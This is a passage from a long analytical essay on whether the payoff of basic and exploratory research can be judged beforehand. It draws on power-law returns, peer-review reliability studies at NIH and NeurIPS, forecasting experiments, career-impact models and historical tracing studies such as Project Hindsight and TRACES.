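where *m* is the smallest return and the exponent *α* determines how quickly large returns become rare. When *α* is greater than 1, the best-performing fraction *q* of projects produces a share of the total equal to q^(1 − 1/α). With an exponent of 1.2, the top 1% of projects yields 0.01^(1/6), or about 46%, of everything. About 88% of projects return less than the average.

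A funder who has paid for 20 projects of this kind has an 82% chance of having funded none from the top 1%, which produce nearly half the value. After 100 projects, the chance is still 37%. Most short records therefore make research look less valuable than it is, while a few that include a top project make it look far more valuable.

Longer records help, but slowly. Halving the typical error in an average ordinarily takes four times as much data, but with an exponent of 1.2 it takes about 64 times as much.

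| Exponent | Share of the total from the top 1% | Average return, if the smallest is 1 | Increase in data that halves the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 66% | 11 | 2,048 times |
| 1.2 | 46% | 6 | 64 times |
| 1.5 | 22% | 3 | 8 times |
| 3 | 5% | 1.5 | 4 times |

Small differences in the exponent matter a great deal, and a funder has to estimate the exponent from the same record, which contains few or none of the largest results. If the exponent is 1 or less, there is no finite average to estimate.

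Buchanan's *In search of the black swans* reports that the physicist Didier Sornette and colleagues found a similar pattern, called a power law, in the revenues of Hollywood films. It says that returns on new biotechnology drugs, royalties on university patents and the stock-market returns of high-tech start-ups follow the same pattern. These are all financial returns to owners. The value of basic research to the world may be even more unevenly distributed, but nobody has comparable figures for it.

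Sornette concludes that almost any assessment of research over a limited period will be "highly unreliable", because it will include only a few major discoveries. This weakens the objection to step 2 that a funder could know roughly what a thousand grants will return in total. The objection still holds in principle whenever the average return is finite, but if returns are as unequal as in the example, a thousand grants is a small sample. John Holdren's figure of several dollars back for each dollar spent on basic research could change a good deal depending on whether the period studied includes something like the laser.

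Reviewers may still be able to pick out good projects, since a distribution of returns only describes how much projects differ. Data on grants and careers bear directly on how well people can tell projects apart beforehand.

### Can asymmetry replace foresight?

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, draws a more optimistic conclusion from heavy tails. In *The Black Swan* (2007) he argues that people do not need to predict rare events to profit from them. As Buchanan describes his strategy, an investor puts a fair share of their money into something very safe and a smaller share into many risky ventures that could bring very large returns. Venture capitalists similarly expect to lose money on most start-ups and rely on a few very large successes to make up for it.

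The strategy works because a failed project costs only its budget, while a successful one may return thousands of times as much. The funder can therefore gain overall even if nearly every project fails. This is a serious answer to the argument about research, because Taleb can accept that nobody can foresee the result and still deny that funders need to foresee it.

But a lottery ticket has the same asymmetry, and buyers lose money on average. The asymmetry is favourable only if the chance of success multiplied by the size of the success exceeds the cost. So Taleb's funder still has to judge the average return in advance, and as the table illustrates, that can be very hard to learn from experience.

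The cost of each trial also matters. Suppose a funder has 300 to spend on projects that each have a 1% chance of success and return a thousand times their cost if they succeed. On average the funder gets back ten times the money, whatever each project costs. If each costs 1, the funder can pay for 300 projects and has a 95% chance of at least one success. If each costs 100, the funder can pay for only three and has a 97% chance of losing everything.

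Taleb's case is therefore strongest where trials are cheap, as when a laboratory tests thousands of chemical compounds. It is weak for projects like a particle collider, which costs billions and nobody can build 300 times. Physicists had an unusually good argument that they would learn something from the Large Hadron Collider whatever it found, and it is hard to imagine governments paying for it otherwise. Funders need fewer trials if somebody can tell which are more promising, and in some economists' models of research an AI does this.

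The limit on losses is not guaranteed either. A funder can lose only the money it spends, but research can also do harm, and harmful results can be unknown unknowns too. The water bowls in Panama cost almost nothing, but they bred mosquitoes that spread disease.

Another difficulty, which Buchanan notes and Taleb recognises, is that someone who follows this strategy will lose money for long periods and look foolish to everyone else. So will someone who backs worthless long shots. A funder who backs a hundred projects, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 37% chance of seeing them all fail. It may take decades to find out whether a programme of high-risk research is unlucky or bad.

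### Why firms pay for too little basic research

Even a funder who knows the average return may be unable to collect it, as the economist Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). A firm pays for research only if it expects to earn more from it than it costs, but basic research often benefits other people. The findings may be useful mainly to other researchers or in an industry where the firm does no business, and competitors can use them once they are public. The benefits may also take so long that a firm worried about its survival cannot wait. So firms will do less basic research than would be best for society.

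*Promoting Research and Development*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that James Watson and Francis Crick received a tiny fraction of the economic benefits that have come from their discovery of the structure of DNA.

This would be a problem even if everybody could foresee the results, but then the people who stood to benefit could at least agree to share the cost. They can't do that when the results are unknown unknowns. Nobody in 1966 could have asked the company that later developed PCR to help pay for Brock's trip to Yellowstone, because nobody knew of the connection and the company did not yet exist.

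Nelson also explained why some firms pay for basic research anyway. His example was Wallace Carothers, a chemist at Du Pont, whose work on very long molecules led to nylon. Nelson called this work "an unrestricted foray into the unknown" (quoted in Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2019, *Back to Basics*). Du Pont could not have said what Carothers would find, but it made so many chemical products that it expected to have a use for almost any breakthrough in the field. A firm with a broad range of products therefore doesn't need to predict where the research will lead.

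Akcigit and colleagues tested this with data on French firms from 2000 to 2006. Firms with a broader range of activities spent a larger share of their research budgets on basic research, as Nelson's argument predicts. The researchers then built a model of the whole economy and estimated that firms do not take into account 68% of the benefits that basic research in one industry brings to others. In their model, the best policy is to subsidise firms' basic research by 49% and their applied research by 11%.

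These figures put a value on basic research without naming a single future result, which counts against the strongest form of step 2. But they estimate only what an average project contributes, and the model relies on patent citations to measure how much later inventions owe to earlier ones. An economist writing for OpenMind is much more sceptical, calling the benefits of basic research "essentially unmeasurable". He adds that knowing unexpected benefits are likely hardly helps a government decide how large its science budget should be or how to divide it between fields. Nelson's original argument has the same limitation, since it gives a reason to think that private spending is too low but doesn't show by how much.

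In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) says that in 1959 he had not properly understood what was wrong with using well-behaved probabilities to describe the uncertainties of research. In many of the cases he and others studied, the people involved "did not even imagine the path that actually unfolded". This led him to develop, with Sidney Winter, a theory in which technology advances through competing efforts and later selection among them.

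In 1959 he still partly believed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, but his study of how the transistor came about changed his mind. He now thinks that most modern research, including research at universities, is in fields defined by their practical uses, such as oncology and materials science. This makes research easier to value. Someone who funds basic research on cancer knows which patients its discoveries are meant to help and roughly how many there are, even though they cannot list the discoveries in advance.

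## How well is research judged before it is done?

For decades, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), a US agency and the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has kept the scores that expert reviewers give to proposals. Researchers have compared these scores with what the research later produced and found that they predict it to some extent, which suggests that exploratory research can be partly judged in advance. How useful the scores are depends on whether they are used to predict the result of a single project or the average result of many.

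### What NIH scores predict

NIH sends each proposal to one of about 200 committees of scientists. Up to three members read it closely, and the committee then discusses and scores the more promising proposals. NIH converts the scores into percentiles, where 0 is best, and mostly funds proposals in that order until the money runs out.

In a 2015 paper in *Science*, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared the review scores of 137,215 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008 with what the grants produced. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant, the citations to those papers and the patents that drew on them. Grants with a score about 10 points worse had, on average, 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers. These differences remained after Li and Agha allowed for the field, the year, and the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution, so the committees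 were not just rewarding people with good records.

The scores were better at predicting the biggest successes. A score 10 points worse went with 22% fewer papers among the 0.1% most cited of their year. Most of this difference was among the grants with the best scores. A grant with a score near 0 produced about 0.05 more of these papers than one near 10, which is as many as the average grant produced in total. There was practically no difference between scores of 20 and 30. This counts against the view that committees can recognise only safe, incremental work, although Li and Agha could not see what the rejected proposals would have produced.

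In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, the scores explained less than 1% of the variation in productivity. A grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half only 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers might only identify the best fifth of proposals, leaving NIH to choose among them by lottery.

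These results are compatible. In the reanalysis, each one-point improvement in score went with 9.6 more citations, so a 10-point advantage went with 96 more. That is about a third of the average in Li and Agha's data, 291 citations per grant. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far grants typically fell from that average, was 574. A difference of 96 would therefore be hardly noticeable between two grants, but it would almost always show up between the averages of two groups of a thousand grants each, because chance typically moves the gap between those averages by only about 26 citations.

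Some of the 96 may also be unrelated to the reviewers' judgement. Fang and colleagues point out that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while NIH was becoming more selective. Later grants therefore tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha avoided this problem by comparing grants from the same committee and year.

### How far reviewers agree

If two qualified people reach opposite conclusions about the same proposal, at most one of them can be right about its value. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals, all of which NIH had funded. They found no agreement among the reviewers about which proposals were better. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. *Reviewers of NIH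 grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) reports that each reviewer was consistent from one proposal to the next, but that reviewers differed in how they turned the number of weaknesses into a score.

In a much larger study published in September 2026, *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, about 89,000 of which had complete enough data to analyse. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers. For a single review, it was between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder.

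Averaging several reviews helps, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one review has reliability *R*, the average of *n* independent reviews has reliability

Rₙ = nR / (1 + (n − 1)R)

With three to five reviews per application, the reliability of the Norwegian funders' review scores was between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, which researchers usually call good, they would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

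Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what Hesselberg and colleagues had expected. Reviewers' habitual harshness or leniency accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications, so training reviewers or replacing the strict ones would probably achieve little.

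Some of this disagreement may be useful, since a chemist and a clinician should notice different things. But it may do the most harm to unusual proposals. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) note in *Choose Your Moments* that agencies usually decide by a simple average of the scores, and that more novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high scores and so less likely to win funding. A proposal to look for life in near-boiling water can then miss out on funding because one reviewer sees no point in it, even if another loves it.

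Low agreement among reviewers also limits how closely any method meant to replace them can match their judgments, as *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) notes. It doesn't limit how well such a method can predict a project's results. Even somebody who knew exactly how each project would turn out would disagree with the reviewers much of the time.

### Judging papers that are already finished

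Reviewing a finished paper should be easier than reviewing a proposal, because reviewers can read the result instead of guessing what it will be. The organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, have twice tested their reviewers' consistency by sending about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees.

The first experiment was in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence, who had chaired the conference, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 37.5%. Roughly half the papers that either committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

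By 2021 the conference was more than five times as big. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed about 203 of them (23%, against 35% expected by chance), and again a different committee would have changed about half the list of accepted papers. For 24 papers, one committee was unanimous for acceptance and the other for rejection.

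The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One committee of each pair chose 29 papers in all for a talk or other special attention, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Using review scores, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that a more selective conference would have made more arbitrary choices. Authors were not much better at judging their own papers. When co-authors ranked the papers they had written together, they disagreed roughly a third of the time.

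Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations that the 2014 papers received in the seven years after the conference. They then calculated the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. It was 0.05 among the 414 accepted papers, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.22 among the 680 rejected papers they managed to trace. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

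### Why a weak correlation can mislead

Most of these studies look only at work that reviewers had already approved, which causes a statistical problem called restriction of range. If a funder supports only high-scoring proposals, the funded projects have similar scores, and small differences in score cannot explain much of the difference in results. The low-scoring proposals would have shown whether the scores work, but the funder did not pay for that research.

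For example, suppose the correlation between score and later success is 0.5 across all proposals, which would make the reviewers rather good judges, and the funder pays for the top-scoring fifth. If scores and success both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the funded projects is only about 0.26. Someone who studied only those projects would conclude that scores explain 7% of the variation in success, when they explain 25% across all proposals.

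Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, showed the same effect for agreement between reviewers. They used real scores for 2,076 NIH applications and 72 applications to a smaller programme, covering the full range of quality. Reliability was above 0.6 in both, but when they kept only the top proposals, the estimate often fell to zero. They therefore reject the conclusion others drew from Pier's experiment, that peer review is completely arbitrary. That experiment had only 83 ratings of 25 funded proposals, so an estimate of zero was quite likely even if the reviewers agreed to some extent.

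But restriction of range doesn't fully explain the reviewers' poor performance. In another experiment, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had not funded, and their agreement was still low. The reanalysis by Fang and colleagues corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09 among well-scored grants. If the bell-curve assumption held, the correlation among all proposals would be about 0.19, which is better but still modest. Citations fit that assumption poorly, so this correction is only rough.

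A funder that can afford one proposal in ten also has to choose within the restricted range of stronger proposals, which is harder than eliminating the bad ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed about 81% of the time on whether poorer applications deserved funding, but only about 34% of the time on the top-scoring ones. An overview, *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024), reports that the best rejected proposals do as well on average as the accepted ones by publication measures. Hesselberg and colleagues add that the process is unreliable if a different set of reviewers would probably have reversed the decision, whatever the statistical reason.

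### Do citations measure value?

Almost all of this evidence uses citations as a proxy for value. They are easy to count, and they record what other scientists found useful enough to mention. But they miss a result's use in industry, medicine or public policy, and they depend on things other than the quality of the idea. In the NeurIPS data, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, ahead of their scores for quality and their judgments of likely impact. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers confident and later attracts citations.

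Citations are a particularly doubtful measure for step 2 because they mainly reflect value that people in the same field recognise fairly soon, which is the kind reviewers have the best chance of foreseeing. Someone who evaluated Brock's Yellowstone grant in 1974 with a complete count of its citations would still have been nine years too early to see PCR. Reviewers who predict citations therefore do not necessarily predict the unconceived results that the argument is about.

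Patents are a somewhat better test, since many belong to private firms that had nothing to do with the original proposal. In Li and Agha's data, a score 10 points worse was associated with 14% fewer patents citing the resulting papers. This suggests that reviewers have some ability to pick research that others will later use, even when nobody could have predicted the use.

A funder that kept only the grants its reviewers rated best would still miss a lot of valuable research. In 2025, Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat asked in *Science* what would have happened if NIH had been 40% smaller. They identified the grants whose scores would have missed the cutoff, then checked the patents on 557 drugs approved since 2000. Just over half of the drugs had a patent that cited research from at least one of those grants. A citation doesn't prove that the drug depended on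 the research, but the drug's developers evidently found it relevant.

### Forecasting a single result

People can also forecast the outcome of a particular experiment, and researchers can check those forecasts exactly. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid about 10,000 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes, under 18 conditions. Some received more money per press, some worked for a charity, and some heard how well others had done. DellaVigna and Pope told 208 academic experts the results for three conditions and asked them to predict the other 15.

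The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results, and more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Some experts overestimated a condition's effect and others underestimated it, so their errors largely cancelled out. Famous and senior experts did no better than the rest. When the task was only to rank the conditions from least to most effective, students and other non-experts did as well as the experts.

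DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt reported in 2025 on a much wider range of studies, the first 100 projects on a website where researchers invite forecasts before they have their results. The site had collected 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results. Forecasters expected larger effects than the researchers found, but the average forecast was still quite informative about which effects would be large. Academics did slightly better than other people. Expertise in the study's field did not help, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

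Other researchers have used prediction markets to forecast whether a published finding will hold up when somebody repeats the experiment. Traders buy and sell a share that pays a dollar if the replication succeeds, so a price of 70 cents means they put the chance at about 70%. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, and one below as a prediction of failure, the markets were right about 73% of the 103 replications in four projects across psychology, economics and other social sciences. They did best in a project that covered 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, where they were right about 18. Someone who had predicted success every time would have been right about 13, the number that replicated.

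All these forecasters faced known unknowns, because they knew what the possible results were. DellaVigna and Pope told their forecasters the conditions and the unit of measurement, and a replication either succeeds or fails. The studies show that expert opinion is informative about the next step in a line of research that somebody has already specified, particularly when a funder averages many opinions. They cannot show whether the same experts would have foreseen a result nobody had thought of, such as a white petunia.

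### Careers

Since projects are so hard to tell apart, some funders try to choose people instead. In a 2016 paper in *Science*, Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists with careers of at least 20 years. They put each physicist's papers in order of publication and found that any paper in the sequence was equally likely to be the one with the most citations ten years after publication. They called this the random-impact rule. For a physicist with 40 papers, the first had about a 1 in 40 chance of being the most cited, and so did the last.

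Scientists have long seemed to do their best work fairly young. Under the rule, a simple explanation is that many of them publish most at that age. Similarly, a lottery winner who bought most of their tickets in their thirties probably won in their thirties, even though every ticket had the same chance.

The same data also contained large and lasting differences between people. Sinatra and colleagues described the citations to a paper as

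c = Q × p

where *p* is the luck of the particular paper, drawn from the same distribution for everybody, and *Q* is a number for each scientist that stays much the same throughout a career. A scientist with a *Q* twice as high can expect twice as many citations from equally lucky papers. Estimates of *Q* from someone's early papers helped to predict their later totals and prizes. So a funder can learn something about whom to back, but nothing about which of that person's papers will be the great one.

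Physicists who stay in research for 20 years are a selected group, so restriction of range is a problem here too. *Q* also measures citations, and may partly reflect a well-known name or a good laboratory. In 2018 Lu Liu and colleagues, including Sinatra, found that a scientist's best papers tend to come close together, in a hot streak that lasts about four years. The streak's starting point still looks random, but a funder may be able to recognise a streak once it has begun.

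Aaron Clauset, Daniel Larremore and Sinatra discussed how far such methods can go in a 2017 essay in *Science*. Citations and careers follow regular patterns that computers can learn. But a discovery is valuable because it is new, and a method that learns from data can draw only on what has already happened. The three also warned that predictions can be self-fulfilling. If funders give money to the people a model predicts will succeed, those people will have better equipment and more students, so they will succeed more often, whether or not the model was right about them. The model would also become harder to test, since the people turned down would have had no chance to prove it wrong.

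### Why an average can be steadier than its parts

Suppose every project costs 1 and has a 5% chance of returning 40, but otherwise returns nothing. The average return is 2 for each 1 spent, and no reviewer can tell the projects apart.

| Projects funded | Chance that all fail | Usual return per 1 spent (at least 95% of the time) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% | 0 or 40 |
| 10 | 60% | 0 to 8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.4 to 4 |
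| 1,000 | practically zero | 1.5 to 2.6 |

A funder who backs one project will probably lose everything, while one who backs a thousand can be almost sure of a profit, even though each project is just as unpredictable. Nobody can say which 50 or so of the thousand will succeed, but it is very unlikely that only 10 will.

The calculation assumes that the projects succeed or fail independently. If all thousand depend on the same theory of a disease and the theory is wrong, they will all fail, and the portfolio is no safer than a single project. The total return from a thousand grants is therefore more predictable when they are spread over many ideas than when they are all in one fashionable field. The example also limits payoffs to 40. Sornette's point about major discoveries implies that when returns are heavy-tailed, the average return becomes predictable much more slowly as projects are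 added.

### What research returns in total

Instead of adding up projects, economists can start with the total and work backwards. Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers did this for the whole US economy in 2020. Suppose the country stopped all research and development for one year. It would save the share of national income it normally spends on research, *s*. It would also miss that year's growth, *g*, and so its income would be lower by about *g* in every later year. At a discount rate of *r*, that permanent loss is worth *g*/*r* today. The benefit of each dollar of research is therefore

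benefit per dollar = g / (r × s)

With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and research spending of 2.7% of income, the result is about 13 dollars.

This assumes that all growth comes from research and arrives immediately. Jones and Summers then allowed for the years it takes to put new ideas into use and for the investment in machinery that firms also need. They found it difficult to get the return below 4 dollars for each dollar spent. When they included benefits that income figures largely miss, such as better health, the return could exceed 20 dollars.

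This method is less vulnerable to heavy tails than a sample of grants, because total growth over many decades reflects the transistor, the laser and PCR as well as all the projects that produced nothing. But it gives only an average for the past. The next dollar may return less than the average dollar did, especially if new ideas are becoming harder to find.

In a 2019 paper, Azoulay and colleagues estimated how extra NIH funding affects patenting by private firms. They used quirks in the agency's rules that gave some areas of research more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. Simply comparing well-funded and poorly funded fields would have been misleading, because NIH may give more to fields that are already promising. An extra 10 million dollars led to 2.7 more patents. Roughly half of the patents linked to NIH research were for a different disease from the one the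 grant was meant to address.

That last finding bears on step 2. A panel that judged a grant by its stated purpose would have missed about half of this kind of benefit. But an agency that knew the pattern could budget for unplanned uses without knowing which disease they would help with. The number of patents is a poor measure of their worth, so this is a better estimate of how often useful things happen than of how much they matter.

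Technology costs provide another example of progress that people can forecast without knowing where it will come from. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond collected cost records for 53 technologies, including transistors and solar panels, and published the results in 2016. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock. They pretended to be at various points in the past, made forecasts from the data available at that time, and compared them with what happened next. The typical size of the errors grew roughly as the model said it should:

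error² ≈ K² × (t + t²/m)

where *K* is the size of the yearly shocks, *t* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of years of data. The first term comes from the shocks that accumulate along the way, and the second from not knowing the trend exactly. With yearly shocks of 15% and 30 years of data, a forecast for next year will typically be wrong by about 16%. A forecast for ten years ahead will typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction.

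That error is large, but the forecaster knows roughly how large. If a technology has been getting 10% cheaper every year, its cost should fall by almost two thirds in a decade, so even an unlucky result is likely to be an improvement. Forecasters can make this prediction without knowing which inventions will lower the cost, but only for a technology that already exists and has a price. Nobody could have predicted the cost of PCR this way in 1960, because it had not been invented. Long cost records also tend to come from technologies that succeeded, so they may make progress look smoother than it is.

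### What a funder can judge at each level

If all this evidence had been available in 1966, the National Science Foundation would have had good reason to think that its budget as a whole would repay the country several times over, and that a fair part of the benefit would turn up in places nobody had planned. It could also have spread its grants widely enough to take some comfort in the average return.

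The reviewers of Brock's proposal could have distinguished it from a badly designed one with some confidence, and could have used his earlier work to judge how good his later work would be on average. Choosing between his trip and another sound proposal in microbiology would have been much harder. Their scores would have been somewhat better than chance, and more useful over a thousand such choices than for this one. If he had specified an experiment with a few possible outcomes, they could have forecast the result fairly well. But nothing in these studies suggests that any number of reviewers could have foreseen PCR.

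Step 2 is therefore too strong. People can judge the value of exploratory research in advance when they judge projects in large groups, and they have a slight ability to rank single projects, even for the most cited papers. Step 2 would hold if it claimed only that nobody can pick out the project that will matter most, or say why it will matter. The slight ability to rank projects also counts against the idea that research is wholly blind, since a small advantage repeated over thousands of choices can add up to a lot.

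## Were past advances planned or found?

The reviewers' slight ability to rank projects is only weak evidence about how major advances happen. Step 3 is the claim that they happen through trial and sorting, not design. A historian can test this claim by asking whether anyone specified the result of a past advance beforehand and chose the steps to reach it. The answer is sometimes mixed, because people can specify a result and then reach it by a step they never planned.

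### Five famous cases

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming returned from holiday to his laboratory at St Mary's Hospital in London and found mould in one of his bacterial cultures. The bacteria near the mould were dissolving. He had not been looking for a drug that summer, though he had been interested in bacteria-killing substances since finding one in tears and mucus several years earlier. Popular accounts often stop there. Duke Today (2014), for example, says only that penicillin "resulted from a spoiled bacteria culture".

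Fleming's mould juice was too weak and unstable to be a useful medicine, and he mostly used it to keep unwanted bacteria out of laboratory cultures. In 1939 Howard Florey, Ernst Chain and Norman Heatley at Oxford set out to purify it. The following May they gave eight mice a lethal infection and treated four of them with penicillin. The next morning only the treated mice were alive. American government laboratories and drug companies then worked towards the specified target of producing more penicillin, and by the Normandy landings of June 1944 the Allied armies had enough for their wounded. Luck played a part even at this stage, when one laboratory tested moulds from all over the world and found its most productive strain on a rotting cantaloupe from a local market.

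Penzias and Wilson discovered the cosmic microwave background by accident, but another group was already preparing to look for it. Loeb (2012) recounts in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature* that they were trying to reduce the noise in an antenna at Bell Labs and could not get rid of some of it. About 30 miles away, at Princeton, Robert Dicke's group had worked out that a hot early universe should have left such radiation behind, and was building a receiver to look for it. Penzias heard about this and telephoned Dicke, and the two groups published side by side in 1965. If Penzias and Wilson had started a year or two later, astronomers might now describe the discovery as a successful prediction, like those of Neptune and the Higgs boson.

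CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, took much longer. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka were sequencing a bacterial gene when they noticed an odd pattern of repeats beside it, and they reported that they did not know its function. Francisco Mojica, who had found similar repeats in salt-loving microbes in Spain, realised in 2003 that the stretches of DNA between them matched viruses. This suggested that the repeats were part of an immune system, and scientists at Danisco, a company that sold bacterial cultures for making yogurt, confirmed it in 2007. None of them was trying to edit genes. In 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed that they could direct one of the system's proteins to cut any DNA sequence they chose, and within months other groups had it working in human cells.

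That last stage was design, and biologists were already pursuing its goal before they had the tool. They had been editing genes since the early 2000s with proteins that were laborious to make. In 1987, a funder could have listed a cheap way to cut DNA at a chosen place as a result worth having, but nobody could have known that Ishino's repeats would lead to it.

The atomic bomb is a standard example of planned success. The Manhattan Project began in 1942 with the goal of building one and tested it in July 1945. But the bomb depended on nuclear fission, which Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found unexpectedly in Berlin in December 1938, when they bombarded uranium with neutrons and got barium, a far lighter element than they expected. Leo Szilard had already thought of using a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and applied for a patent the next year, before anyone knew of an element that would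 sustain one.

The leaders of the Manhattan Project did not know which steps would work. They funded plutonium production and several methods of separating uranium isotopes at the same time. In 1944 they had to abandon their first design for a plutonium bomb because plutonium from the reactors would have started reacting too early.

The Moon landing comes closest to pure design. In May 1961 President Kennedy announced the goal and a deadline, and the next year NASA compared several routes and chose one. The physics was centuries old, and *Innovations in the exploration of outer space* describes how earlier military and civilian research had built up much of the necessary technology. But engineers had no theory good enough to stop the flame in the main rocket engine from becoming unstable. They set off small bombs inside running engines and kept changing the fuel injector until the flame steadied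 itself each time, which took about 2,000 full-scale tests.

Penicillin, CRISPR and the atomic bomb each began when somebody found a fact of nature while looking for something else, and other people then designed a use for it. Whether such an advance counts as planned depends largely on the date the historian chooses as its start. Penicillin was a discovery if the work began in 1928, but mostly a design if it began in 1939. Studies that tried to settle the question by looking at more cases had the same problem.

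### Tracing advances back to their sources

In the 1960s the US Defense Department assigned teams of specialists to find out whether its spending on research had paid off. The teams examined 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of equipment, including missiles, a torpedo and a transport aircraft. Each team compared its system with an older one that did roughly the same job, listed the new ideas that made the newer one better, and traced each idea back to the people who had first worked on it. The final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), describes 710 "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it.

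Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who ran the project, classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3% came from undirected science, meaning research not aimed at any practical need. Nearly 95% of the events were responses to a need the military had already recognised. These findings seem to strongly support the case for design, and they upset many scientists, as Physics Today reported in *Scientists Assail Hindsight, Agencies Mull Broader Study*.

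However, the teams counted only work done since the Second World War, and they left out whatever the old and new systems had in common. So Maxwell's equations added nothing to the count for science if engineers had used them in both the old radar and the new one. The final report acknowledges this limitation, saying that people who wanted a smaller amplifier but did not know the physics of electrons in solids would hardly have invented the transistor. It adds that a search for new power sources would not have led to the atomic nucleus without the work of Marie Curie, Enrico Fermi and others.

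The report also contains evidence that the plans were less complete than the totals suggest. Only 61% of the events were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. The builders of at least three systems started work after being wrongly assured that all the necessary knowledge already existed. The designers of one of these, the Lance missile, knew what they wanted, but about 41% of its events happened after development had begun.

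The National Science Foundation, which pays for much of the country's undirected research, commissioned a reply from researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES (1968) followed the history of five civilian innovations as far back as the 1850s. They were the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a technique in chemistry. About 70% of the events in the study were "non-mission" research, done for the sake of knowledge, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

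The TRACES data show roughly how much the time window matters. About 70% of the events were non-mission research, 20% were research with a practical mission, and 10% were development work. Twenty years before the innovation, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened, but only 38% of the mission events had. Out of every 100 events, a study covering only those last 20 years would have counted 21 of the 70 non-mission events, 12 of the 20 mission events and at most 10 development events. The non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to about half.

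Half is still far more than 0.3%, so the window cannot explain the whole difference. The choice of cases probably explains much of it. The Defense Department studied improved versions of existing equipment, while TRACES studied things that were new when they appeared. The two studies also used different categories, and each TRACES team classified its own events without detailed rules. A longer window is not automatically fairer, because nearly everything can be traced to Newton if the window goes back far enough. In many of the weapon systems, the teams found fewer events the further back they looked beyond about five years before development.

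Both studies gave every event the same weight, although the transistor presumably mattered more than an improved seal on a torpedo. If a few results make up much of the total value, as step 1 assumes, an accurate count of events could still mislead readers about where the value came from.

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps tried to avoid some of these problems in a 1976 paper in *Science*. They asked doctors to choose the ten most important recent advances in treating diseases of the heart and lungs, then worked out what doctors had needed to know before each advance was possible. Open-heart surgery, for example, required drugs to stop blood from clotting. Jay McLean had found one, heparin, in 1916 while looking for substances that make blood clot. Of the 529 key articles Comroe and Dripps identified, 41% had nothing to do with a clinical problem when they were written, and 62% were basic research.

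At most 41% of the articles were both basic and unconnected with medicine, so at least 21% were basic research by people who had a clinical problem in mind. Comroe and Dripps counted research as basic if it looked for the mechanism behind an effect, and a doctor can look for the mechanism of a particular disease. Most of the key articles came from researchers who were aiming at a clinical problem.

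The study was influential, but when Grant, Green and Mason (2003) tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies, they concluded in *From Bedside to Bench* that, as reported, it was not repeatable, reliable or valid. They then used publication databases instead to examine the research behind five advances in that field. Going back about 17 years, they could describe only 2% to 21% of it as basic. They warned against reading too much into these figures. The 17-year window is also close to the one used in the weapons study, which scientists had criticized as too short.

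None of these studies directly tested whether a result was an unknown unknown. They recorded why people did the research, and people with a practical aim can come across something nobody had conceived of, as the petunia researchers did. All of them also began with successes and worked backwards, so they cannot show how often either kind of research fails.

### How often do researchers find what they were not looking for?

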